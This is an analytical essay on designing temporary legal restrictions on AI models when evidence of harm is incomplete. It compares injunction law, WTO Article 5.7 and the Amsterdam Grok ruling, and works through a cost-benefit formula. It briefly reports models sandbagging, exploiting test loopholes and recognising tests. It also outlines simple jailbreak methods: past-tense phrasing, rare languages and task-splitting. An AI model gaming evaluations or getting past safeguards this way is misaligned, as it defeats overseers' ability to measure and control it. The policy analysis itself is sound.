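# Designing Provisional Restrictions on AI Systems While Evidence of Harm Is Incomplete

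## What a provisional restriction is and where its rules come from

A provisional restriction is a temporary limit on developing, releasing or using an AI system that an authority imposes before the evidence of harm is complete. A government might order a developer to hold back a new model for sixty days, offer it only to vetted customers, or switch off one of its functions while someone investigates the suspected harm. Two older bodies of law have rules for acting on incomplete evidence. Courts grant interim injunctions to preserve the existing situation until trial, and Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures lets states restrict imports when there is not yet enough scientific evidence to judge them.

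A provisional restriction differs from a permanent ban, a standing licence requirement and a fine, although all four can feel much the same to a developer. An authority imposes a permanent ban after examining a system and deciding that nobody should have it. A standing licence requirement covers a whole class of systems, whether or not anyone suspects a particular one, and still applies to the next system after one has passed. A fine punishes past conduct and need not take the system off the market. A provisional restriction involves no finding that the system is dangerous or that its developer broke a rule. It applies while a question about the system is open, and it should end when somebody answers that question. In practice these categories overlap. A temporary order that an authority keeps renewing becomes a ban, and routinely holding back every new model for a month of official testing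 amounts to a licence requirement.

An authority acting on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of error. A wrongful restriction limits a system that turns out to be acceptable, so the developer loses revenue and users miss out on its benefits. A wrongful delay leaves unrestricted a system that turns out to be dangerous. An authority that demands more proof before it acts will commit fewer wrongful restrictions but more wrongful delays. Better evidence reduces both errors, but it takes time to gather, and the authority must decide whether to leave the system available in the meantime.

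### Why so much is unknown at release

The problem is most serious with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are at or near the most capable of their time. Developers test these models before release, sometimes at length. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that these test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

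Part of the gap exists because people put a general-purpose model to more uses than any test designer can list. Standard test scores can also fail to reflect important changes in a model. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

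A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Experimenters have also seen models score below their real ability, which is called sandbagging. It is much less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Even so, it weakens clean test results, the most reassuring kind of evidence, because a harmful model could also produce them.

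Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as a classifier that blocks certain requests. Before release, a limited number of testers attack a safeguard under a deadline, but after release anyone can try. Many look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and some jailbreaks have been very simple. Researchers have defeated safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, writing in a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting a task into steps that look innocent one at a time. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that such attacks were succeeding less often than before, though still at a relatively high rate. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, nobody can recall the model once a weakness is found.

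Some harms are too rare or too slow for a test to catch. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a one per cent chance of finding it, while a service with ten million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. Slow harms are even harder to detect in testing. There is early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of the people who use AI companions become lonelier. A few weeks of testing before release could hardly have revealed either effect.

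An authority also lacks evidence that developers already have. They know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons. Evidence may therefore be incomplete because nobody has it, which calls for more research, or only because the regulator hasn't seen it, which calls for disclosure.

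In 2025, several AI developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies released the models with additional safeguards as a precaution, in effect restricting their use before the question was settled.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench interventions that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. Ordinary lawmaking adds to the problem because major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. The report makes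 no specific policy recommendations.

A provisional restriction is one response, and it helps with some parts of the dilemma more than others. Because it is temporary, it addresses the fear of entrenchment, provided that it does end, but it does not make a badly chosen measure effective. It also creates a new problem if some harms appear only when a system is in use, because an order that stops its use also stops the flow of evidence about those harms. A model taken off the market for three months may be no better understood at the end than at the beginning, unless someone has studied it in the meantime. Courts and trade lawyers have both had to address where the missing evidence will come from, and they answer differently.

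### The interim injunction

An interim injunction is a court order that binds a party until the court decides the case. Suppose a firm believes a rival's new product copies its patented design. It sues, but the trial may be a year or more away, and by then the rival may have taken the market. So the firm asks the judge to stop the sales in the meantime. The party claiming the right makes the request, and it may be a person, a company or a public agency.

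The judge decides quickly, mostly on written statements, and does not settle who is right. The tests vary between legal systems, but judges often consider whether the claimant faces irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment cannot remedy. If the judge grants the order, the defendant has to obey it even though the claimant has not yet proved the claim.

At trial, both sides present their full evidence, witnesses face cross-examination, and the court decides. A claimant who wins may get a permanent injunction in place of the interim one. If the claimant loses, the interim order ends, and the defendant may be able to recover its losses from security, which is money or a promise that the claimant gave in advance in case the order proved mistaken. American courts call the interim order a preliminary injunction. In an emergency, an American judge can also grant a temporary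 restraining order, which lasts days, before hearing the other side.

### The sanitary agreement and its Article 5.7

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the trade rules that its member states have agreed to. One set of those rules, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, has been in force since 1 January 1995. It governs the measures states take to protect people, animals and plants from pests and diseases, and people and animals from contaminants and toxins in food. These measures include import bans, quarantines, inspections and testing requirements.

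The negotiators were opening up trade in farm products and did not want governments to use health rules to win back the protection they were giving up, as Prévost (2003) explains in *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a teaching text for the United Nations. A ban on discrimination would not have been enough, because a rule that treats foreign and domestic produce alike can still shelter local farmers. The negotiators therefore required a scientific justification that outsiders could check. Under Articles 2.2 and 5.1 of the SPS Agreement, whose text appears in FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, a state may apply a sanitary measure only as far as necessary, must base it on a risk assessment, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence".

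What counts as a risk assessment depends on the danger. For contaminants in food, the state evaluates the potential for adverse effects on health. For pests, it evaluates how likely the pest is to arrive, establish itself and spread, what the consequences would be, and how the measures under consideration would change the risk. The assessment can be qualitative, and the risk need not reach any minimum size, but the assessment must address the specific risk in dispute. In a case about hormone-treated beef, the WTO's appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, rejected European studies that did not examine the hormone residues at issue. It also held that an assessment should consider "risk in human societies as they actually exist" as well as risk in the laboratory. A benchmark score alone would not meet that standard for an AI model. Once a state has identified a risk, it may choose how much protection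 it wants, including a target of zero risk.

Article 5.7 covers the state that cannot yet make such an assessment. It consists of two sentences, from which the Appellate Body has drawn four requirements:

1. The relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient.
2. The state must base its measure on "available pertinent information", which can include the findings of international organisations and the measures of other states.
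3. The state must seek "the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of risk".
4. The state must review the measure in the light of that information "within a reasonable period of time".

Insufficient evidence has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Niu (2007), in *Can Article 5.7 of the WTO SPS Agreement be a Model*, traces it to a dispute over Japanese restrictions on American apples, in which the Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient when it does not permit an adequate risk assessment. Scientific uncertainty alone does not meet this test, because scientists can disagree or be unsure about a detail and still know enough to assess the risk.

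Lang (2008) explains in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement* that the requirements about insufficient evidence and available information apply when a state adopts a measure, while the duties to search and to review apply for as long as the state keeps it. A state that fails to meet any of the four can no longer rely on Article 5.7 and has to justify the measure under the ordinary rules. However, Lang argues that a state that neglects the research should have to do it rather than lose the measure.

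The four requirements come from a trade dispute over the codling moth. Japan barred eight kinds of fruit and nut, including apples and walnuts, because they can carry the moth, according to the WTO's appeal report, *Japan* (1999). An exporting country could get the ban lifted for a product by proving that another treatment, in practice fumigation and sometimes cold storage too, protected Japan equally well. It then had to run further tests for each additional variety of the same fruit. The United States challenged this variety-by-variety testing, and Japan argued, as a fallback, that the requirement was a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The United States said the measure was 48 years old and could hardly be called provisional. (Japan's plant protection law dated from 1950, but its written testing guidelines only from 1987.) Japan lost the Article 5.7 argument because it had not sought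 the information needed to settle whether variety mattered.

### What each model offers a designer

A court can grant an injunction against an AI company as it can against any other, but no state could invoke Article 5.7 against an AI model, because the sanitary agreement covers pests, diseases and the safety of food and animal feed. The article is still useful as a template, and Niu proposes it as one for any field in which governments invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that they may act against grave threats before full scientific certainty. Several treaties contain that principle without legal conditions for its use, while Article 5.7 sets four. Niu also credits the article with success, which is too generous because Japan relied on it in both the moth and the apple disputes and lost both times. The cases do show that a tribunal can apply conditions of this kind to a real restriction.

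The two models differ mainly in what they protect and for how long. A court protects a claimed right until judgment, while a state acting under Article 5.7 protects health until a risk assessment is possible. The state also has an evidence duty, an obligation to gather the information needed to settle whether the restriction is justified. A court can do without such a duty because a trial will follow and each side has its own reasons to bring evidence.

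A preliminary injunction stands until a trial establishes the facts, but when a government holds back a frontier model, there is ordinarily no trial scheduled. An official who copies the injunction without the trial has given nobody the job of finding the facts. Article 5.7 is the closer model in this respect because it assigns that job. It fits AI less well in another respect, because food and plant inspectors can draw on international guidelines for assessing risk, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe the measurement of AI capabilities and their effects as immature and fragmented. An AI restriction that lasts "until a risk assessment is possible" could therefore last a long time unless the authority says at the outset which tests would be good enough.

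## Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to act

An authority has to decide whether what it already knows justifies a restriction before it designs one. American judges set a fairly high threshold for interim orders, while English judges set a low one. Under Article 5.7, the threshold concerns the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of harm.

### What courts require before trial

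In the leading American case, *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, because the sound can injure marine mammals or disrupt their behaviour. The Navy replied that nobody had documented a sonar injury to a marine mammal in 40 years of training there. The group pointed to the Navy's own modelling, which predicted about 170,000 disturbances. The lower courts sided with the group and ordered the Navy, among other things, to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

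The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a claimant must show that it is likely to win at trial and to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. The appeals court had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm because the group's legal case was strong. The Supreme Court found that too lenient, though it put no number on "likely". It decided the case on the last two parts of the test, concluding that even if the sonar did harm the whales, the Navy's need for realistic training mattered more. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and would have kept the older sliding scale, on which judges sometimes accepted less proof of harm from a claimant with a very strong case.

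The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept part of that scale. Its territory includes California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a case about logging in a burned Montana forest, the court held that a claimant who raises only "serious questions" about the law can still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor. But the claimant must still show that irreparable harm is likely. The test therefore helps claimants whose legal theory is untested, but not those who lack good evidence of harm, as people worried about a new AI model often do.

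English judges apply a much lower initial threshold. In *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975), an American company held a patent on absorbable surgical stitches, and a rival was about to launch a competing product in Britain. The Court of Appeal refused an injunction because the company had not made a convincing initial case. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored it. Lord Diplock wrote that the claimant needs only "a serious question to be tried", meaning a claim that is not frivolous, because a judge cannot resolve conflicts of evidence from written statements. The judge then considers whether money could compensate either side for a mistake, and which side stands to suffer more. The judge considers the strength of the case again only as a last resort.

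English judges make an exception when an interim order would in practice end the dispute before trial, and look harder at who is likely to win. This could matter a great deal for AI. A frontier model can lose much of its commercial value within months of its release, so a developer could fairly argue that a three-month order decides the case.

In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a government agency seeking a temporary court order must pass the same four-part test as any other claimant, unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Starbucks had dismissed several workers who were organising a union in Memphis. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, asked a court to order Starbucks to reinstate them while it dealt with the complaint. The lower courts required the agency to show only "reasonable cause" to believe that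 the company had broken the law, and that an order would be "just and proper". The Supreme Court said that this looser test would let an agency succeed with any legal theory that was not frivolous.

An American regulator that asked a court to hold back an AI model would have to prove likely harm, and the judge would not simply defer to the regulator's initial view. A legislature can set a lower threshold for AI, but it has to write that threshold into the statute.

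The same test can also protect a restriction, because the burden falls on whoever asks the court for an order. In 2026 Minnesota prohibited software developers, website operators and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts from a photograph that did not show them, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued, and on 29 July it asked for a temporary restraining order, almost three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused, saying that such a delay suggested the harm was not immediate, according to the Ukrainian-language *Judge Rejects xAI's Request to Block Minnesota's Ban on "Nudify" Apps* (Syzov, 2026). A court could draw the same conclusion if an agency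 held its evidence for three months before seeking an urgent order.

On 4 September Frank also denied a preliminary injunction. Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*. Frank called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later. A month later an appeals court paused the law while xAI appeals, according to IBTimes UK's *Minnesota's Ban on AI-Generated Fake Nudes Put on Hold* (2026). Within ten weeks, courts had refused two requests to block the law and granted a third, with no trial on any of the facts.

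### When evidence is insufficient under Article 5.7

The WTO's tribunals have been strict about when evidence is too poor for an adequate risk assessment.

*Japan–Apples* (2003) concerned Japan's rules for keeping out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Japan admitted American apples only from disease-free orchards with a 500-metre buffer zone and three inspections a year. Scientists had studied fire blight for some two hundred years, and their work indicated that ripe apples without symptoms were very unlikely to spread it. Japan argued that some uncertainty remained. The Appellate Body held that this was not enough to justify a provisional measure. If it were, a state could keep such a measure forever, since some uncertainty remains after any amount of research. The Appellate Body did leave room for provisional measures where long study has not produced reliable results,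 but it found that this was not true of fire blight.

*EC–Biotech* (2006) concerned bans by six European countries on genetically modified maize and oilseed rape. The European Communities (now the European Union) had already approved the crops, but European law let a member country impose a "safeguard" ban if it had new grounds for concern. The Communities' scientific committees had assessed the crops before approval, and they stood by their conclusions after reviewing the six countries' reasons for the bans. The WTO panel took these assessments as proof that a risk assessment was possible, so the countries could not use Article 5.7. The bans then failed under the ordinary rules because no risk assessment supported them.

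The European side had argued that evidence might be enough for a scientist but not for a cautious legislator. The panel disagreed, reasoning that how much risk a legislator will accept is separate from whether anyone can measure that risk. This distinction would be useful in AI policy. Suppose a developer and a government institute have both tested a model thoroughly and agree that a small risk remains. An official who finds that risk unacceptable disagrees with them about policy. The official may be right, but should argue openly for a lasting rule instead of describing the evidence as incomplete.

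### How settled evidence can become insufficient

The long dispute over hormone-treated beef made the doctrine more flexible. The Communities banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. They lost the first case in 1998, and the United States and Canada retaliated with extra duties on European goods. *United States* (2008), the WTO Appellate Body report usually known as *Continued Suspension*, describes the Communities' second attempt in 2003. They kept a permanent ban for one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and relabelled the ban for the other five as provisional under Article 5.7. They still excluded the same meat, but said that they had now complied and that the duties should end.

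An expert committee of two United Nations agencies had already assessed all six hormones. A WTO panel reasoned that after so much work, only a "critical mass" of new evidence that shook "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge" could make the evidence insufficient again. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this. It described scientific change as a spectrum from routine advances to rare paradigm shifts. Routine advances do not make old evidence insufficient, but waiting for a paradigm shift would be "too inflexible". New evidence is enough if it comes from a qualified and respected source and casts doubt on whether the old evidence still permits an objective assessment, even if the new evidence could not support an assessment on its own.

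The Communities, for example, pointed to more sensitive detection methods, which had found that children before puberty naturally have less oestradiol in their bodies than scientists had assumed. If the natural level is lower, the same residue in beef is a larger addition relative to it, and an assessment that used the old figure may have understated the risk. The finding does not prove that hormone residues in beef hurt children, but the Appellate Body gave it as an example of evidence whose significance the panel had missed.

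A state cannot show that the evidence is insufficient just by pointing out that more research is possible, because more research is always possible. Disagreement among scientists doesn't show it either, because a state may base an ordinary measure on a respectable minority view. A state that wants a very high level of protection may need to study questions that others ignored, but its preference does not determine whether the evidence is sufficient. The state also has to identify what evidence is missing.

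The tribunal never decided whether the ban on the five hormones met this standard, saying that it could not complete the analysis. The United States and the European Union settled in 2009 with a deal on imports of hormone-free beef. The ruling is therefore more useful for stating the test than for showing how a real measure would fare under it. Mercurio and Shao (2010), in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*, nonetheless welcomed it as more deferential to regulators than the earlier cases while still setting clear boundaries. They also note that some critics had attacked the WTO's approach for stopping states from protecting their citizens, while others had objected that leniency would let protectionism back in.

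Something like the oestradiol finding could easily happen with an AI model. A developer's safety assessment assumes that its testers found roughly everything the model can do. If a respected laboratory then finds a way of prompting the same model that doubles its score on a dangerous task, the old test results lose much of their value, even though nobody has been harmed and the full extent of the model's abilities is still unknown. A provisional restriction would then be defensible. A newer benchmark on which the model scores slightly higher would be one of the routine advances.

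### What "available pertinent information" requires

For food and plant diseases, the requirement that evidence be insufficient rules out many cases. Almost any new frontier AI model would meet it, because methods for assessing AI are still immature. Whether a provisional restriction on AI is allowed would therefore depend mostly on the second requirement, "available pertinent information".

In *Continued Suspension*, the WTO Appellate Body said that a state may act provisionally only if there is some evidence that a risk may exist, but not enough to assess it. The measure must also have "a rational and objective relationship" to that evidence. In an emergency, a state may act on limited information, and a tribunal will consider the emergency when judging how well the state then carried out its research and review.

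Applied to AI, this would rule out an order based only on the general idea that powerful models might be dangerous. The information has to concern the model being restricted, or at least a feature it shares with models that have caused trouble. It also has to support the specific restriction. Evidence that a model is unusually good at finding unknown software flaws could support limits on its use for security work, but it would not justify stopping the model from translating documents unless the authority could explain why a narrower limit would not work. A government could rely on tests by another government's institute, or on other countries' restrictions on the same model. Those restrictions deserve some suspicion, because countries may be copying one another and relying on the same piece of evidence.

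### A weak signal of a grave harm

The differences between these thresholds are easiest to see in a hard case. Suppose a respected laboratory tests a newly released model and, in one session, gets what looks like real help with a biological weapon. Nobody has repeated the test. The laboratory guesses there is roughly a 5 per cent chance that the help is genuine and that the model would make a mass-casualty attack possible for people who could not otherwise attempt one.

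An American judge would first ask which law the developer had broken, and there may be none. Even with a valid legal claim, the request would probably fail. Under *Winter*, the claimant must show that harm is likely, however many lives are at stake, and a 5 per cent chance is hard to describe as likely. The Ninth Circuit's variant does not help, since it relaxes only the legal question. Judge Richard Posner's 1986 formula, which multiplies each side's harm by its probability, would let a large harm make up for its low probability, but *Winter* leaves little room for it.

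An English judge would also need a legal claim. If the claim were serious, the judge would then consider the consequences of a mistake. Money can compensate a developer for lost sales but cannot compensate people who have died, so the judge might well grant the order.

A government with a rule like Article 5.7 could act at once, even if nobody had broken a law, because the evidence is insufficient for an assessment but comes from a respected source, and a limit on the model's biological functions fits the finding. The government would then have to find out whether the result was real.

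If a dozen laboratories repeat the work over the next year and agree that the true figure is 5 per cent, the American judge still refuses. The government can no longer rely on Article 5.7, because the risk has now been assessed. It can adopt a permanent measure instead, since the sanitary agreement lets a state aim for zero risk. If the laboratories find that the apparent help was useless, the restriction has to end.

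A claimant with little evidence loses in an American court, whereas a state may act provisionally under Article 5.7 only while the evidence is insufficient. The American test will tend to delay restrictions wrongly when the danger is improbable but enormous. Article 5.7 will tend to produce wrongful restrictions if it is applied to a field where almost nothing counts as an adequate assessment. The evidence required should therefore depend on the harm. If the feared harm is limited and later payment could largely repair it, an authority should have to show that it is likely. If the harm would be irreversible and affect many people, specific and credible evidence of a possible risk should be enough, provided that the restriction is narrow and someone is responsible for reviewing it.

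### The Amsterdam judgment on Grok

The Amsterdam District Court in the Netherlands made a decision of this general kind about an AI system on 26 March 2026. From around 29 December 2025, users of the social media platform X could edit posted images with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that in eleven days people used it to make about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. According to the court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), which cites these figures, the companies responded by restricting image generation to paying users in early January and adding technical safeguards on several dates up to 20 January.

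Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, thought the safeguards did not work and regulators were moving too slowly. It sent a formal demand on 4 February, received no answer, and applied for interim relief on 19 February against xAI and the two companies that run X. The judge heard the case on 12 March and ruled two weeks later, five weeks after the application.

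Both sides agreed that nobody should be able to use Grok to undress real people without their consent or to make child sexual abuse material. They disagreed about whether the companies had done enough to prevent it. The companies' lawyers wrote on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted such images. In court they described the safeguards and reported that they had retried Offlimits's prompts in the version of Grok built into X, which refused them. They also argued that users make the images, with Grok as their tool.

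Offlimits submitted screenshots of its own tests, dated 9 March. (The judge treated the companies' denial as written on the same day, although the judgment quotes it from the letter of 6 March.) Offlimits had used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok had not checked whether he consented. The companies did not dispute this. Offlimits had also generated pictures of a girl it described as about 14. These were harder to judge because the girl was fictional, her age was uncertain, and the most sexualised picture contained no explicit nudity. The judge did not decide whether that picture was legal, but held that it at least showed that users could push at the limits.

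The judge also found gaps in the companies' account. They claimed that Grok could not generate child abuse material, but also said that a 100 per cent guarantee was technically impossible. Their January measures covered Grok within X and on its website but apparently not in its separate app. They had never tested prompts that specified a child's age, because such prompts are illegal, so they had no basis for saying that those prompts would fail. Any developer legally barred from running such a test would have the same problem, and an authority that wants the test would have to authorise someone to run it.

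The court based its conclusion on reasonable doubt ("gerede twijfel") about the companies' safeguards (Rechtbank Amsterdam, *Vonnis in kort geding*, 2026). In a criminal trial, reasonable doubt about guilt leads to acquittal, but here the doubt counted against the companies that relied on the safeguards, even though the judge did not find that the safeguards generally failed. According to *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), the companies had not demonstrated that their measures were effective, and the justified doubt about this also made the case urgent enough for interim relief.

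It is reasonable to place the burden on the companies, because xAI controls Grok and can test it far more thoroughly than a foundation with a handful of accounts. The companies' failed attempt to repeat the result was also weak evidence, since a generative model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, and they reported on only one of the ways to access Grok. Still, the standard is severe. One video and a few pictures don't show how often the safeguards fail, and no developer can remove all reasonable doubt about whether a bad output is possible. The judge remarked that the companies would owe no penalties if they really had made such images impossible, as they claimed, but this hardly answers their other argument that perfection is impossible.

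The decision was reasonable because so much was already certain. The harm had happened on a huge scale, and each new image of this kind would break the law. The only open question was whether the repair had worked. A government that wanted to hold back a model because nobody could rule out its misuse for weapons should not rely on this judgment, because the harm itself would be in doubt.

The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. It also prohibited the companies behind X from offering Grok on the platform while the breaches continue, though the order against the American company is narrower than the one against the Irish company. Jahangir reports that each company had to confirm in writing how it had complied within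 ten working days of receiving the judgment. The penalty is €100,000 per day of non-compliance, up to €10 million per company. A company that ignored the order would reach that limit after 100 days, and Offlimits would then have to return to court to seek stronger measures.

The order took effect immediately, whether or not anyone appealed. There were no public reports of an appeal by early December 2026, though one may have been filed.

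### Grading evidence about an AI system

Officials will rarely have a reliable estimate of how likely a new model is to cause harm. They can more easily establish where a piece of evidence came from, whether anyone has checked it, and which questions it leaves unanswered. The four grades of evidence below run from weak to strong. A lower grade should be enough to justify a restriction when the feared harm is more severe and harder to reverse, because waiting for a recorded incident makes no sense when the first one could kill thousands of people.

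1. An anonymous claim that a model is dangerous, with no prompts, outputs or model version attached. Nobody can check it, and a competitor or a disgruntled employee could have invented it. It can justify questions to the developer, an order to preserve records, and an urgent test. It should not limit anyone's access to the model. If the claim includes enough detail for a tester to try it, the authority may be able to replace it with better evidence within hours.

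2. A reproduced test, in which someone independent of the first tester gets the same dangerous output from the same version of the model and records how many attempts it took. This is specific evidence of a possible risk, so it would probably count as pertinent information under a rule like Article 5.7. It can support a short restriction on the function concerned, or a requirement to strengthen a safeguard. By itself it would seldom satisfy *Winter*, because a dangerous output on a tester's screen has not yet hurt anyone.

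3. A comparison with other models, in which testers give the same task to systems that people can already use, and to people with only a search engine. This measures marginal harm, the harm that a system adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. If rival models do equally well, restricting one of them protects almost nobody, and the authority should either address the whole group or leave the model alone. If the model is far ahead on a task that matters, the authority has a case for a wider limit, such as access for vetted users only.

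4. A recorded incident, in which investigators have traced actual harm to the system. This can support the strongest measures, including withdrawal, and it is the evidence most likely to persuade an American judge. Past harm is not quite enough, however, since an interim order exists to prevent future harm and the developer may have fixed the fault. The authority should therefore test the system again after the repair, as Offlimits did on 9 March.

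## Weighing a wrongful restriction against a wrongful delay

An authority that has graded its evidence still has to decide how much suspicion is enough to act on. That depends on how much harm a wrongful restriction or a wrongful delay would do, and lawyers have a short formula for comparing the two.

### From Leubsdorf's idea to Posner's formula

In 1978 John Leubsdorf, an American law professor, complained that courts worded the test for a preliminary injunction in many different ways and gave little reason for preferring one version. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (Mullenix, 1987) recounts that he proposed a single aim for judges who must decide quickly, which was to choose the course with the smaller probable loss of rights, counting only losses that cannot be remedied later.

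Leubsdorf gives the example of a poor person who claims an extra $20 a month in welfare payments. With that money the claimant could buy food in bulk, which would add $32 a month in purchasing power. The trial is five months away, so the claimant has $160 at stake and the welfare agency has $100. Neither could recover its loss afterwards, because the claimant has no money to repay and the law bars suits against the agency for past months. The judge gives the claimant a 40 per cent chance of winning. If the judge refuses to order payment before trial, the probable loss is 40 per cent of $160, or $64. If the judge grants the order, it is 60 per cent of $100, or $60. The judge should therefore grant the order, even though the claimant will probably lose at trial.

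Eight years later a federal appeals judge turned this into algebra. In the case before Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a small maker of surgical staplers had cut off its American distributor, and the distributor had won an injunction that kept the contract alive until trial. Posner upheld the injunction and wrote that a judge should grant one only if

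P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, and so the probability that refusing the order would be a mistake. Hp is the irreparable harm the plaintiff would suffer from that mistake. Granting the order would be a mistake with probability 1 − P, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant would then suffer. Harm to outsiders counts toward Hp or Hd, depending on which decision causes it. Harm that a later payment would repair counts toward neither, so a bond that covers the defendant's losses reduces Hd.

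Posner put no figures into the formula. The distributor was holding between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers, and the maker was too close to insolvency to pay damages. But the maker did 99 per cent of its business with this distributor and filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction. Posner accepted that pushing a firm into bankruptcy is a real harm, but thought the distributor's claim was strong and the order should stand. A start-up with a single AI model would be about as vulnerable to a restriction on that model as the stapler maker was to the injunction.

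To apply the formula to a provisional restriction, let P be the probability that the AI system is dangerous enough to justify the restriction, Hp the harm to the public from a wrongful delay, and Hd the harm to the developer and its users from a wrongful restriction. A legislature could tell an agency to use this formula, although *Winter* largely prevents judges from using it.

### The break-even probability

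The two sides of the formula balance when P × Hp = (1 − P) × Hd. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives P × Hp = Hd − P × Hd. Moving the last term across gives P × (Hp + Hd) = Hd, and so

break-even P = Hd / (Hp + Hd)

The authority should restrict the system if the probability of danger is above this value and leave it alone if the probability is below. When the two harms are equal, the break-even is 50 per cent. When a wrongful delay would do nine times as much harm as a wrongful restriction, it is 10 per cent. In Leubsdorf's welfare case it is 100/260, or about 38.5 per cent, so the claimant's 40 per cent chance is just above it.

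This version is easier to use than the original because an official who cannot estimate P exactly may still be able to tell whether it is above or below the threshold.

In an invented example, a government suspects that a newly released model can break into the payment systems of small banks without human help. If the model is acceptable, a 30-day restriction would cost the developer and its customers $50 million. If it is dangerous, leaving it available would let criminals do $2 billion of damage, none of which the victims could recover. The break-even probability that the model is dangerous is 50/2,050, or about 2.4 per cent.

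Testers put the probability that the model is dangerous at 5 per cent. The expected cost of leaving it available is $100 million, which is 5 per cent of the $2 billion that a dangerous model would cost. The expected cost of restricting it is $47.5 million, which is 95 per cent of the $50 million lost by restricting a harmless model. The government should therefore restrict the model, although it is very probably harmless.

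### Marginal harm

Now suppose that criminals can already get 90 per cent of the dangerous capability from rival models, and that damage is proportional to capability. Restricting the new model would avert only its marginal harm of $200 million, so the break-even probability rises to 50/250, or 20 per cent. At a 5 per cent probability of danger, leaving the model available has an expected cost of $10 million, against $47.5 million for restricting it. This reverses the earlier decision, although the model and the evidence about it are the same.

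The assumption that damage is proportional to capability needs checking in each case. If rival models can do everything except the last and hardest step of a break-in, they may be useless to criminals, and the marginal harm of the new model stays close to $2 billion. Honest customers can also switch to rival models during the restriction. If customers bear $20 million of the $50 million cost of a wrongful restriction, and switching spares them nine-tenths of their loss, the total cost falls to $32 million. The break-even then falls from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent, still well above 5 per cent.

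An authority that considers only marginal harm can go wrong when several models are equally dangerous. If there are five such models, each adds little to the harm the other four could do, so an authority that assesses them one at a time will never restrict any of them, even though together they make the full $2 billion of damage possible. The authority should repeat the calculation for the group. At $50 million each, restricting all five would cost at least $250 million, and probably much more because customers would have no substitute. The break-even probability for the group is therefore at least 11 per cent.

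A leading model's marginal harm also shrinks as its competitors catch up, so the case for restricting it is strongest at release and weakens over the following months, even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

### What waiting for evidence is worth

So far the example has assumed that a 30-day restriction prevents the $2 billion of damage, but it may only postpone the damage. If the restriction ends and nobody has learned anything, the criminals can start on day 31. The restriction has then achieved nothing, unless the banks used the month to strengthen their systems.

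The benefit therefore depends on the chance that tests during the restriction would expose a dangerous model, so that the authority could keep it off the market or the developer could repair it. Call that chance q. Assuming for simplicity that the tests never condemn an acceptable model, the authority should restrict when

P × q × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

The length of the restriction matters too. If the losses from a wrongful restriction build up evenly over time, a five-day restriction costs about $8.3 million instead of $50 million. The table shows how these changes affect the invented example.

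| Situation | Harm averted if the model is dangerous | Loss if it is acceptable | Break-even | Decision at P = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, tests always expose the danger | $2,000 million | $50 million | 2.4% | Restrict |
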